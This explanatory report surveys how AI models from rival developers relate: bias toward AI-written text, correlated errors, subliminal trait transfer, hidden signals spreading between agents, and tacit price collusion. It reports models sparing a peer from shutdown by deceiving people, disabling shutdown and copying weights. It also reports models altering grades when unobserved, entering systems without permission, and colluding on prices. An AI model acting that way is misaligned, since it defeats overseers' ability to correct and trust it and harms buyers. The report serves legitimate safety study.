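Models may favour AI-written text whichever company's model produced it. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, had models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models usually preferred the model's version. According to Żatuchin, every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones in 77% to 95% of trials, while human judges chose them in 36%. Better writing is therefore unlikely to explain the models' preference, unless they noticed a quality that people missed.

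The same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them, so Żatuchin could test whether each one favoured its own. After adjusting for each writer's overall appeal and each judge's general preference for machine-written text, the extra preference for a model's own text averaged 1.9 percentage points. This was not significantly different from zero, but the study could reliably detect only a preference of about 3.4 points or more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no extra preference for each other's text either, though one pair from one company is weak evidence about model families.

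If current models share this preference for machine-written text, buying agents from every developer would favour sellers whose pitches were written by a model, whichever company made it. People who write their own pitches would lose out. Laurito and colleagues warn that this could amount to discrimination against humans in markets where agents make the choices. But the experiment used models as old as GPT-3.5, and none of them faced consequences for a bad purchase.

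### Sparing another model from shutdown

In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported "peer-preservation", in which a model acts to protect another model from being shut down. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to a peer's shutdown if completed, and that all seven acted to preserve the peer. The researchers describe models that deceived people, disabled the shutdown and copied the peer's weights elsewhere. According to an earlier Fortune (2026) article, some models that were supposed to grade a peer pretended to do so accurately when they thought people were watching, then altered the scores when they thought nobody was.

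These results don't show that models favour their own family. Testing that would require changing the peer's developer while keeping everything else the same, and changing the peer's label separately. Models from several companies all protected a peer, which fits a general reluctance to shut down AI systems at least as well as it fits family loyalty. A blog post from Duke University (2026) suggests that safety training against causing harm may overgeneralise, so that models treat deleting a working AI "partner" as harm.

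Another possible explanation is that the models were playing a role. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned peer-preservation and that the models learned of their relationship with the peer from documents in the test environment. This answers the objection that the researchers asked for the behaviour, but the documents still set up a story about two connected AI systems, and a model trained on human writing may continue that story as a person would. A useful control would replace the peer with an ordinary program that has the same history of working with the model.

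Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, treats the behaviour as the third stage in a sequence. In the first stage, models resist changes to themselves, and in the second, they use blackmail or espionage when threatened with replacement. The sequence organises the findings but doesn't show that one stage leads to the next.

Models don't protect their peers in every setting. In the exclusion game, every agent voted in every round to remove another agent from the system, and unlabelled groups of nine always reached their target. Those models were smaller, and the rules required them to vote, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that a task's framing strongly affects whether a model treats another agent as something to protect.

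### Who should see the labels?

Hiding the names of model families from agents is an easy way to prevent factions, but somebody needs to know who trained each agent. Investigators of the German wiki and of the agents on Tencent's cloud had to infer this from network addresses, code and odd habits. Del Giudice and colleagues propose that agents see only what their peers can do. An orchestrator, the software or person that assigns the work and controls what the agents see, would keep a record of who made each model and use it to choose models for tasks, fix faults and hold the right company accountable.

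This is practical when one operator assembles the group, because the operator already knows the models and writes the prompts. The operator could assign a monitor from a different family, as Anderson recommends, without telling the other agents the monitor's family.

On an open marketplace, no single party writes all the prompts, and any operator can tell its agent what it believes about the others. The platform could take on part of the orchestrator's role by verifying each agent's developer and model at registration, then showing other agents only a pseudonym. Investigators could look up the real identity after an incident. The addresses that OpenAI publishes for its page-fetching tool already make this partly possible, since a website's owner can check them without showing them to visiting agents. But such a register works only if the platform can turn away unregistered agents, which the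 German wiki could not do.

Agents can also reveal or invent an identity themselves, as some did with their usernames on the wiki. Because false names attracted support too, an attacker could give its agent the family name of the agents it wants to influence. Soffer and colleagues recommend verifying identities externally. This would prevent impersonation but not factions, since true names divided groups at least as sharply as false ones in most of the experiments. Signed agent cards in the A2A protocol could also lead to factions if they display the developer's name to other agents. Soffer and colleagues also recommend collecting each agent's answer before it sees anyone else's, which would have preserved the Qwen agent's correct answer to the science question.

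Anonymity can also hurt the agents' operators, though it sometimes protects them. A buyer that knew it was facing Qwen's flagship could exploit its weakness as a seller, so hiding the name would protect Qwen's operator. But in the shared-pool game, partners that knew they were playing with Qwen could have covered its missing last payment. An agent's record of past conduct might give partners that information without revealing its model family. When an agent's record conflicted with its group's in Chen's experiments, 11 of 15 OpenAI models relied on the individual's record. The four smallest still relied on the group's, so a platform that serves small, cheap models might have to show the record and hide the family.

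## How much do rival developers' models share through their training?

Models from rival developers can be related in three ways. Two companies may build on the same starting weights, one may train its model on the other's outputs, or both may use much of the same data and similar methods. These connections have different effects. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and more capable models do so more often. But when one model is trained on meaningless data that another generated, it picks up the other's preferences only weakly if the two started from different weights.

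### Weights, outputs and data

Anyone can continue training a model whose weights are public. If two firms each fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen, the resulting models are closely related, even if they are sold under different names. Agents built on them would appear to come from different developers.

Models' names don't always show whether they are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, got the same 3,100 or so questions wrong and chose the same wrong answer on all but about four. Even two closely related Llama models from Meta matched less often, on 97% of their shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between Google's model and Writer's.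 The two models may share weights or outputs, or the leaderboard may have recorded one model's answers under both names.

Overlap in data is much more common. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) reviews what developers have published about their training. Versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama, Google's PaLM, Microsoft's Phi and AI21's Jamba all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM also used Wikipedia and collections of books. Since 2023, developers have mostly stopped publishing such details, so outsiders can't measure how much the training data of current models overlaps.

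### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may train on only the teacher's text or also on the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word, which carries far more information. A company that pays to use a rival's closed model mostly gets text. Anyone can compute the full probabilities from an open-weight model.

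In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. Outsiders can't easily check such a claim, because the company that holds the usage records is also a competitor. A model's behaviour isn't conclusive evidence either. Tencent's Hy3 often says that it is Claude, but it could have learned this from Claude's answers on public websites as easily as from deliberate distillation.

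Distillation can also happen by accident. Vu and colleagues cite a finding that AI now writes up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. A developer that collects new web pages for its next model will therefore train it on outputs from rivals' models as well as its own.

Vu and colleagues used linear regression, a simple statistical model, to study what happens when companies train models on each other's output. In their analysis, several companies each have private data and also use the same public data. Each company trains a model, posts its output online, then updates the model on a mix of its original data and everyone's posts. Every company's private data gradually influences every other company's model, which can supply information a model lacked. The models also become more alike. Experiments with real language models showed both effects.

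In the simplest case of these equations, each model estimates a single number and all the datasets are equally informative. If new posts have a weight of α in each update, the average gap between two companies' estimates shrinks to (1 − α) times its original size and then stays there. With α = 1/2, half the gap remains however often the companies update, because each company keeps reusing its private data. A company that trained only on what it found online would lose the difference completely.

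In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained stronger models on labels produced by weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The stronger model improved most when the two had made different mistakes before training. A developer therefore has most to gain from training on the outputs of a rival model unlike its own, but doing so probably makes the two models more alike.

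### How often do they make the same mistakes?

Counting how often two models agree is a poor way to measure likeness. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%. They match on 82% without having anything in common. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

k = (observed match − match expected by chance) / (1 − match expected by chance)

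k is 0 for models that fail independently and 1 for models that always fail together. When two models fail equally often, k equals the ordinary correlation between their failures.

Suppose that a firm uses one developer's model to check another's, and that each fails on 5% of cases. If the failures are independent, both models fail on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25% of cases. If each fails with probability p and their failures have a correlation of ρ, both fail with probability

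p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models each fail with probability p = 0.05 and their failures have correlation ρ = 0.5, both fail about 2.6% of the time, ten times as often as if their failures were independent. If the second model checked the first, it would miss more than half of the first model's failures instead of one in twenty.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match and ignores how confident the models were. Goel and colleagues correct both problems with a measure they call CAPA. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products, which gives the chance that the models would agree if each picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities. They then adjust for the agreement expected by chance, as before, assuming that unrelated models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

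"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" used CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, to study 130 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. It sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Comparing only across developers removes the effect of a developer distilling its own models, but one developer distilling another's could still make their mistakes more alike.

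Kim and colleagues used a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

They also estimated how much more models from the same developer agreed. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on 2.2 percentage points more of their shared mistakes than two models from different companies. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on about 13.5 points more. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, a shared architecture with 7.6, and the same rise in accuracy with about 5. An architecture is a network's design, not its weights, so sharing one is only a rough sign of a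 common starting point.

These figures probably overstate how much the models' flaws have in common. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as models, so assuming that models choose evenly among them is a weak baseline. Errors in the answer key are a worse problem. If the key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer appears to make the same mistake, and this affects the most accurate models most. Both studies are from 2025 and don't cover current models.

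Still, Goel and colleagues found that AI judges were more lenient towards models that made mistakes similar to their own. They asked nine models to decide, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. All nine showed this bias, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%). Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

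Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20% got none. Some of the models' agreement is reasonable, because all the firms were filling the same job and a poor candidate should do badly everywhere. But a capable applicant whom several models misjudge in the same way gains little from applying to more firms.

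### Open-ended answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claims that different models give much the same answers even to open-ended requests, which leave more room for variety than multiple-choice questions do. In its main example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers reportedly fell into just two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the data and did not find two clusters. They also objected to using the similarity between answers to unrelated requests as the baseline, because any two answers to the same request will be more alike than that. With a stricter baseline, much, but not all, of the apparent similarity disappeared. Changing the prompt also reliably made the answers more varied, so an operator can reduce the similarity without retraining a model.

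People's answers to the same request are a better standard for judging how similar models' answers are. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett which found that different models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than different people's answers did. The shared prompts can't explain that gap, because the people answered them too.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

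Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the data, an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered and called subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student then often names the owl as its favourite animal.

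Subliminal learning can have a very strong effect. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on about 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. With one training method, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues explain this with an argument that assumes teacher and student have the same starting weights. In a simplified form, call those weights w. Giving the teacher its love of owls changes its weights by a small amount d, to w + d. For any input x, this changes the teacher's output by about J(x)d, where J(x) records how much each part of the output responds to each weight. A student that still has weights w differs from the teacher by exactly this amount. A small training step to close the gap changes the student's weights by

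ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)d

where η is the size of the step. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, take its dot product with d, which is η‖J(x)d‖². This is a squared length and can't be negative. So whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher moves the student towards the teacher's change in weights or, at worst, not along it at all.

The argument fails if the student starts from different weights. The gap between the two models' outputs then reflects every difference between them, and the love of owls is a tiny part of that. The weight at a given position in one network may also have an unrelated function in the other. The student can still learn to produce similar numbers, but it won't necessarily come to prefer owls. Even with shared starting weights, the argument is an idealisation, because many experiments give the teacher its trait through a prompt, without changing its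 weights.

Other experiments also suggest that the signal depends on accidental features of the weights. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy version as both teacher and student. The noise increased the number of meaningless quirks that teacher and student shared, and the trait passed between them more easily.

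Skills can pass this way too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that could count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. Students that started from the same Qwen model as the teacher trained only on the teacher's answers to unrelated everyday instructions, yet their letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points in one setup and 32.5 in another. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, about the same as a control's 9.3%.

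### What passes between different base models

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which parts of two models' histories have to match for one to pick up the other's preferences. They used two families of small models, EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Some versions of Pythia have the same starting weights but saw their training data in a different order, and others differ in both. Student models were trained on numbers produced by a teacher model that preferred a particular animal. The table shows how often a student came to prefer that animal more than every control student did, and how much its preference typically rose in those cases.

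| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median rise among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

Transfer can occur between models with different starting weights, but the effect is usually small. A few students whose starting weights differed from their teacher's did change a lot, by up to 61 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after very long training that also damaged the student's command of language. Feng and colleagues also found that preferences transferred only weakly through numbers between different base models.

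Two models can be partly related, with a common ancestor but different later training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares two versions of OLMo 3, one trained to follow instructions and one to reason. The researchers looked for a direction in each version's internal activity that reproduces the effect of a trait. Each version's direction helped explain the other's biased number lists, though less well than it explained its own. Directions from unrelated model families did not help. A firm's fine-tuned version of an open-weight model could therefore probably receive hidden traits from other descendants of that model.

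Preferences can pass more easily between different base models when the student learns from the teacher's next-word probabilities. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with this method, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage. But the signal is less hidden with this method, because the teacher can assign a high probability to "bear" even if the text never mentions an animal. When the researchers trained a larger Pythia model on a smaller one's most likely words and left out the names of animals, almost none of the preference passed.

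Ordinary text can also carry a preference from one model to an unrelated one. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher model answers everyday instructions, and filters remove every answer that refers to the thing the teacher favours. The preference can still reach a model from another family. Feng and colleagues report that later researchers traced the transfer to faint clues in the wording, which people and AI judges can often detect. If DeepSeek did train on Claude's answers, its models would more plausibly have picked up attitudes that Claude's text expresses than quirks hidden in Claude's weights.

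Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning ordinary training produces. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights fixed. The effect was strongest for medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size and found that the smallest adapters worked best. They also found that training all the weights can pass on a trait, but needs far more data. In the experiment with the cat-loving teacher, training all the weights raised the student's rate to only 3%, compared with 87% for the smallest adapter. A large distillation campaign could supply the extra data, although this matters mainly if the two models started from the same weights.

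A trait acquired this way may also appear only in some contexts. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified the model being trained as Qwen. With the same prompt in place, the trained model named the wolf in 50% of its answers. Without a system prompt it did so in 13%, close to the 9% for a model not trained on the numbers. A firm could therefore test a model under the firm's own prompt, find no sign of the trait, and sell the model to an operator whose prompt brings it out.

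### Hidden signals between agents

Deployed agents can influence each other through what they write, without further training. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested every three-digit number in a model's instructions and kept those that most strongly made it favour a particular animal. For example, telling an agent to love the number 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

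The researchers then put six agents in a chain, all running on Qwen2.5-7B, and told only the first to favour such a number and spread its preference. The agents passed messages down the chain, and the researchers discarded the conversations that mentioned the animal, which were fewer than 1% of the total. Agents further down still named the lion more often than before, although the effect weakened with each step. Conversations about random numbers also raised the rate, so the hidden link explains only part of the rise. In a separate test, a suitable number made other agents in the chain answer factual questions less truthfully.

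Weckbecker and colleagues note that the links between numbers and ideas differ from model to model. In a mixed group, every agent might start to favour 613, but only those running on one model would also start to favour lions. Mixing agents from different developers would then limit the damage, but the number could still spread. An agent from another developer could pass it on without being affected, carrying it from one group of same-model agents to another.

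Ideas stated openly don't face this barrier, since any capable model can read them. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes how a planted idea spread through small groups of coding agents and diverted them from their work, sometimes towards harmful goals. Like the hidden preference, the idea spread more weakly when it had to pass through more agents. According to Anderson, research shows that this kind of spread is currently easy to prevent, but he considers hidden associations much harder to filter out.

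### How alike are copies?

The most closely related agents run on the same model with the same scaffold and similar contexts. Anthropic gives several other examples of such agents acting alike, besides the Claude agents that chose the same branch name or all defected at once. When it asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents in more than one run called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it asked a swarm to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar problems, even though they could have warned each other.

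This similarity can cause problems when resources are limited. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with a fixed capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Using several developers' models might not have prevented this. An agent that asks more often than the others gets more of its jobs through, so flooding the queue benefits each agent even though it hurts the group. Agents with quite different training could work this out. The identical branch names and story titles are better evidence that copies behave alike, because the agents had no incentive to match.

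Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its experiments, since they will have different contexts and presumably won't all be Claude models. It still expects agents that face the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. The studies of shared mistakes support this for agents from different developers, though they test answers to questions rather than actions over many steps.

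### Could one trigger affect every developer's agents?

Anderson argues that misbehaviour set off by something in an agent's context, such as a persuasive message or a hidden trigger, is more dangerous when the agent has copies. If an agent that generally behaves well starts to misbehave in this way, its copies are likely to do the same because they are so alike. They may influence each other, or they may all encounter the trigger in a place they all use, such as a company's main code repository or a popular website. None of them needs to have had a secret goal beforehand, so a test for such goals would not predict the failure.

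Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents on one model, and any new document has a 1% chance of making a given agent misbehave. If the agents respond independently, about ten misbehave for each document. If they all respond alike, none misbehave for 99% of documents, and all 1,000 misbehave for the other 1%. The average is ten per document in both cases, but 1,000 agents misbehaving at once are much harder to contain than ten.

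Now suppose that the company replaces half of them with agents on a rival developer's model that carries the same risk. If the two models respond independently, the chance that all 1,000 agents misbehave falls from 1% to 0.01%. If their responses have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to about 0.5%. In both cases, the chance that half of the agents misbehave rises, because either model could fail. Mixing models therefore helps most where the agents that behave well could stop the others.

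Anderson leaves open how strongly failures would be correlated across different developers' models, and the answer depends on the cause. An association hidden in one model's weights, like the link between 613 and lions, should mostly stay within that model's lineage, but an argument in plain English could reach any agent. During the attack on Hugging Face, some OpenAI agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it, and a rival's agent could have read the same message board. Whether it would have joined in depends partly on how its developer trained it to treat requests from other agents.

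Rival developers' models can also come to share traits through common training data. Anderson thinks accounts of the attack will almost certainly enter future training data and could make later models more inclined to form swarms. He is concerned with successive generations of models, but rival developers collect much of the same public web, so the accounts would probably reach all of them. Someone who planted a trigger on widely copied web pages could also affect several companies' models at once.

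Similar training methods may also lead rival developers' models to behave alike. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all entered real computer systems without permission during tests. All four companies train agents to complete difficult tasks, which may encourage the agents to use any route that works. These incidents show that several developers' models can misbehave in similar ways, but they happened in separate tests, so they don't show that a single trigger would make the models misbehave at the same time.

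The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests come closer, because seven models took part in the same exercise. Nearly all the unsanctioned actions came from Mythos 5 and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the seven models evidently didn't all respond alike to the same kind of opportunity. However, the totals don't show whether the two models misbehaved in the same situations, so they don't establish whether their failures are correlated.

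## Does mixing models make price collusion harder?

Agents that set prices can keep them high without agreeing to, and putting different developers' models in the same market doesn't reliably prevent this. Lee (*Who Leads and Who Collects*, 2026) ran markets of four sellers with models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Overall, markets that mixed models were about as collusive as markets where every seller used the same model, though the outcome depended on which models took part. In other experiments, prices fell when sellers had different time horizons or saw different data, but those sellers mostly used the same model or closely related ones.

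### How prices stay high without an agreement

Economists call this tacit collusion. Each seller could earn more today by undercutting the others, but holds back because they would cut their prices in response. Suppose that a seller earns C per round while everyone charges the high price and D in a round when it alone undercuts. After that, everyone returns for good to the competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone, and each earns P per round. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Keeping the high price is worth

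C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth

D + δP/(1 − δ)

Keeping the high price is at least as good when

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

With profits of D = 22, C = 15 and P = 10, the threshold is 7/12, or about 0.58. At δ = 0.5, keeping the high price is worth 30 and undercutting is worth 32, so the high price does not hold. At δ = 0.7, keeping it is worth 50 and undercutting is worth about 45, so the high price can hold. For the prisoner's dilemma, the same formula gives the threshold of 1/2 found earlier.

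Every seller has to meet this condition, so one impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement. The others also have to notice when someone undercuts. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the condition to two sellers that may miss it. If the rival notices with probability ρ, the threshold becomes

(D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − P))

With the same profits and ρ = 1/2, it rises to about 0.74. A seller's incentive to undercut depends on how much its rival can see, so it is strongest for a well-informed seller with a poorly informed rival.

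The condition shows when high prices can last, but not how sellers that can't talk settle on one. Lee describes two opposite expectations for mixed markets. Copies of the same model should find a common price more easily than different models, because each can predict how the others will react. But a model that keeps its price high could also lead models that follow competitors' prices to raise theirs, which would make a mixed market more collusive than one with only copies of either model.

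### Copies of one model

Most evidence that language models collude on price comes from copies of the same model. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They told the agents to pursue long-run profit and didn't mention coordination, yet prices rose above the competitive level. Small changes in wording had large effects. For example, agents priced quite differently when the prompt added that a lower price typically sells more, although agents without that sentence gave the same information when asked.

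Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents that all paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without any channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic doesn't name the model it used, though its other experiments used copies of Claude. It also doesn't report how high the matched prices were, which matters because sellers that compete hard over identical goods also end up at the same price.

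Researchers often score collusion by profit, where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level, the most the sellers could earn together. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, used this score to compare nine models, each playing against copies of itself.

| Model | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
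| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | Not tested |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

The three closed models all earned more than the competitive profit. Adding a third seller reduced their scores but did not eliminate the extra profit. The exact ranking is less certain because each three-seller score averages only six runs, and these varied widely for some models.

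Test results don't suggest that each developer has its own level of collusiveness. With two sellers, Anthropic's two models were further apart than Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-5. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, scored seven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on collusiveness. OpenAI had both the highest score, 0.71 for GPT-4o, and the lowest, 0.04 for GPT-5.

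### Sellers that differ in patience, data or size

Delta Airlines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares. Keppo and colleagues cite this and ask whether collusion would persist despite the differences between real firms. They used a 32-billion-parameter (32B) reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled into Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Two sellers with costs of $1 a unit set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. The researchers ran each condition ten times. The competitive price was about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92.

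Each agent's prompt set its patience. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95, and short-sighted ones had a factor of 0, so only the current round counted.

| Sellers | Average price ($) | Above the competitive price (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 0 |
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10 |
| One sees the rival's past prices, one doesn't | 1.58 | 7 |
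| One agent, one Q-learning program that no longer learns | 1.51 | 2 |
| One agent, one Q-learning program that still learns | 1.58 | 8 |
| One 32B agent, one 14B agent | 1.78 | 21 |

Prices fell only about halfway to the competitive level, although the condition for tacit collusion implies that a short-sighted seller should bring them all the way down. In a typical run, the patient agent stayed at about $1.65 and the short-sighted one charged about $1.60. This is partly because a seller's most profitable immediate price rises with its rival's. Under the study's demand formula, the most profitable immediate reply to $1.65 is about $1.55. The short-sighted agent charged slightly more than that, and the patient one kept its price up despite being undercut.

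Unequal data had largely the effect that the extended condition predicts. In a typical run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60 and didn't respond when its rival tried a higher price. The better-informed agent then settled at $1.55 and took more of the sales.

Q-learning is an older method in which a program learns the value of each price by trial and error. Keppo and colleagues conclude that pairing a language model with such a program disrupts collusion entirely, because prices never stabilised. But against the program that kept learning, prices were 8% above the competitive level, no lower than with unequal data. For these unstable markets, the researchers report the lower of the two sellers' final prices, so the average was probably higher. The data from German petrol stations, mentioned earlier, also suggest that collusion is harder when sellers differ. According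 to Lee, margins rose when both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. That comparison doesn't cover pairs that use different companies' software.

Keppo and colleagues also tested larger groups of patient agents. Three sellers charged $2.00 on average, four charged $1.63 and five charged $1.51, which the study reports as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive price. These percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers join. With the same demand formula and costs, Lee and Park put it at $1.37 for three sellers, and Lee puts it at $1.33 for four. Four sellers therefore charged about 23% above the competitive price, roughly the same as two. Collusion was still weaker with four sellers by another measure, because their price was only about 40% of the way from the competitive price to their monopoly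 price, compared with more than 70% for two.

The difference in model size barely lowered the price, though the sellers took more than twice as long to settle. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the 32B agent held a steady price early on and repeatedly wrote in its notes about avoiding a price war. The 14B agent changed its price more often and gradually learned to follow. Once the 14B agent had settled at $1.80 or a little more, the 32B agent moved to $1.75, and prices stayed high.

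These results can't show what happens between models from different developers. The 32B and 14B models are both DeepSeek distillations built on Qwen 2.5, and the other pairs of agents used identical models. A check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini also complicates the conclusion that differences between agents protect buyers. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged $2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price. Unequal patience lowered this to $2.00 and unequal data to $2.09, both still above the monopoly price.

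### Sellers from different developers

Lee used the cheapest model from each of four developers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), with reasoning at its lowest setting. Each agent saw everyone's prices from the last 20 rounds and its own short notes. Agents couldn't send messages, and they knew the other sellers only by letters, so they couldn't form blocs based on model family names. Each market had four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one agent from each developer. Lee ran each of these 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

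Sellers in this market had an incentive to undercut each other. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others charged 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduce each rival's to 0.08. For that cut, the threshold for δ is (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54.

The table shows how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit each model captured in a market with copies of itself, and how the models ranked by profit when they shared a market with each other.

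| Model | Gap captured among copies (%) | Rank by profit in mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24 | 1 |
| GPT-5 nano | None | 4 |

The GPT copies' prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, so the copies lost customers and earned little. Their low profits didn't come from competition. A low profit score can therefore occur even when prices are very high.

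Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than their members' same-model markets, and those that included Claude were less collusive. Gemini started at the highest price of the four models and settled at the highest, while Claude started lower and cut its price when its rivals did. Claude's high collusion score against copies of itself thus didn't carry over to markets with other models. Two GPT agents were enough to keep prices from settling in any market, but prices in mixtures of the other three models settled as reliably as in those models' same-model markets.

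Only the market with one agent from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average same-model market. This is the best evidence that mixing models makes collusion harder, but it is weak. One of the four sellers was GPT-5 nano, and the score measures profit, which falls when a seller charges too much as well as when sellers compete, so the lower score doesn't by itself show that buyers paid less.

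Gemini raised the price but earned less than DeepSeek and Claude, because they priced a few cents below it and took more of the sales. Economists have long expected this of price leaders. Qwen gained in a similar way to Gemini's rivals in the shared-pool game, by contributing less than its partners. When a rival newly undercut Gemini in a settled market, Gemini cut its own price only about one time in five, a much milder response than the permanent punishment in the theory. The sellers may have kept prices high more from a habit of staying close to the prices they saw than from fear of retaliation. That habit would also explain why a single high opening price had so much influence.

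Two-seller markets also give little reason to expect that mixing developers reduces collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had firms choose how much to produce of two goods. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply, and they could collude by each leaving one good to the other. The study compared pairs of the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash) with the three possible mixed pairs. According to Lee, the mixed pairs colluded about as much as the same-model pairs.

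These experiments tested only one model from each developer, so the results describe particular models rather than companies. A change in training can also make a developer's models start or stop colluding, as it did with Claude in Vending Bench Arena.

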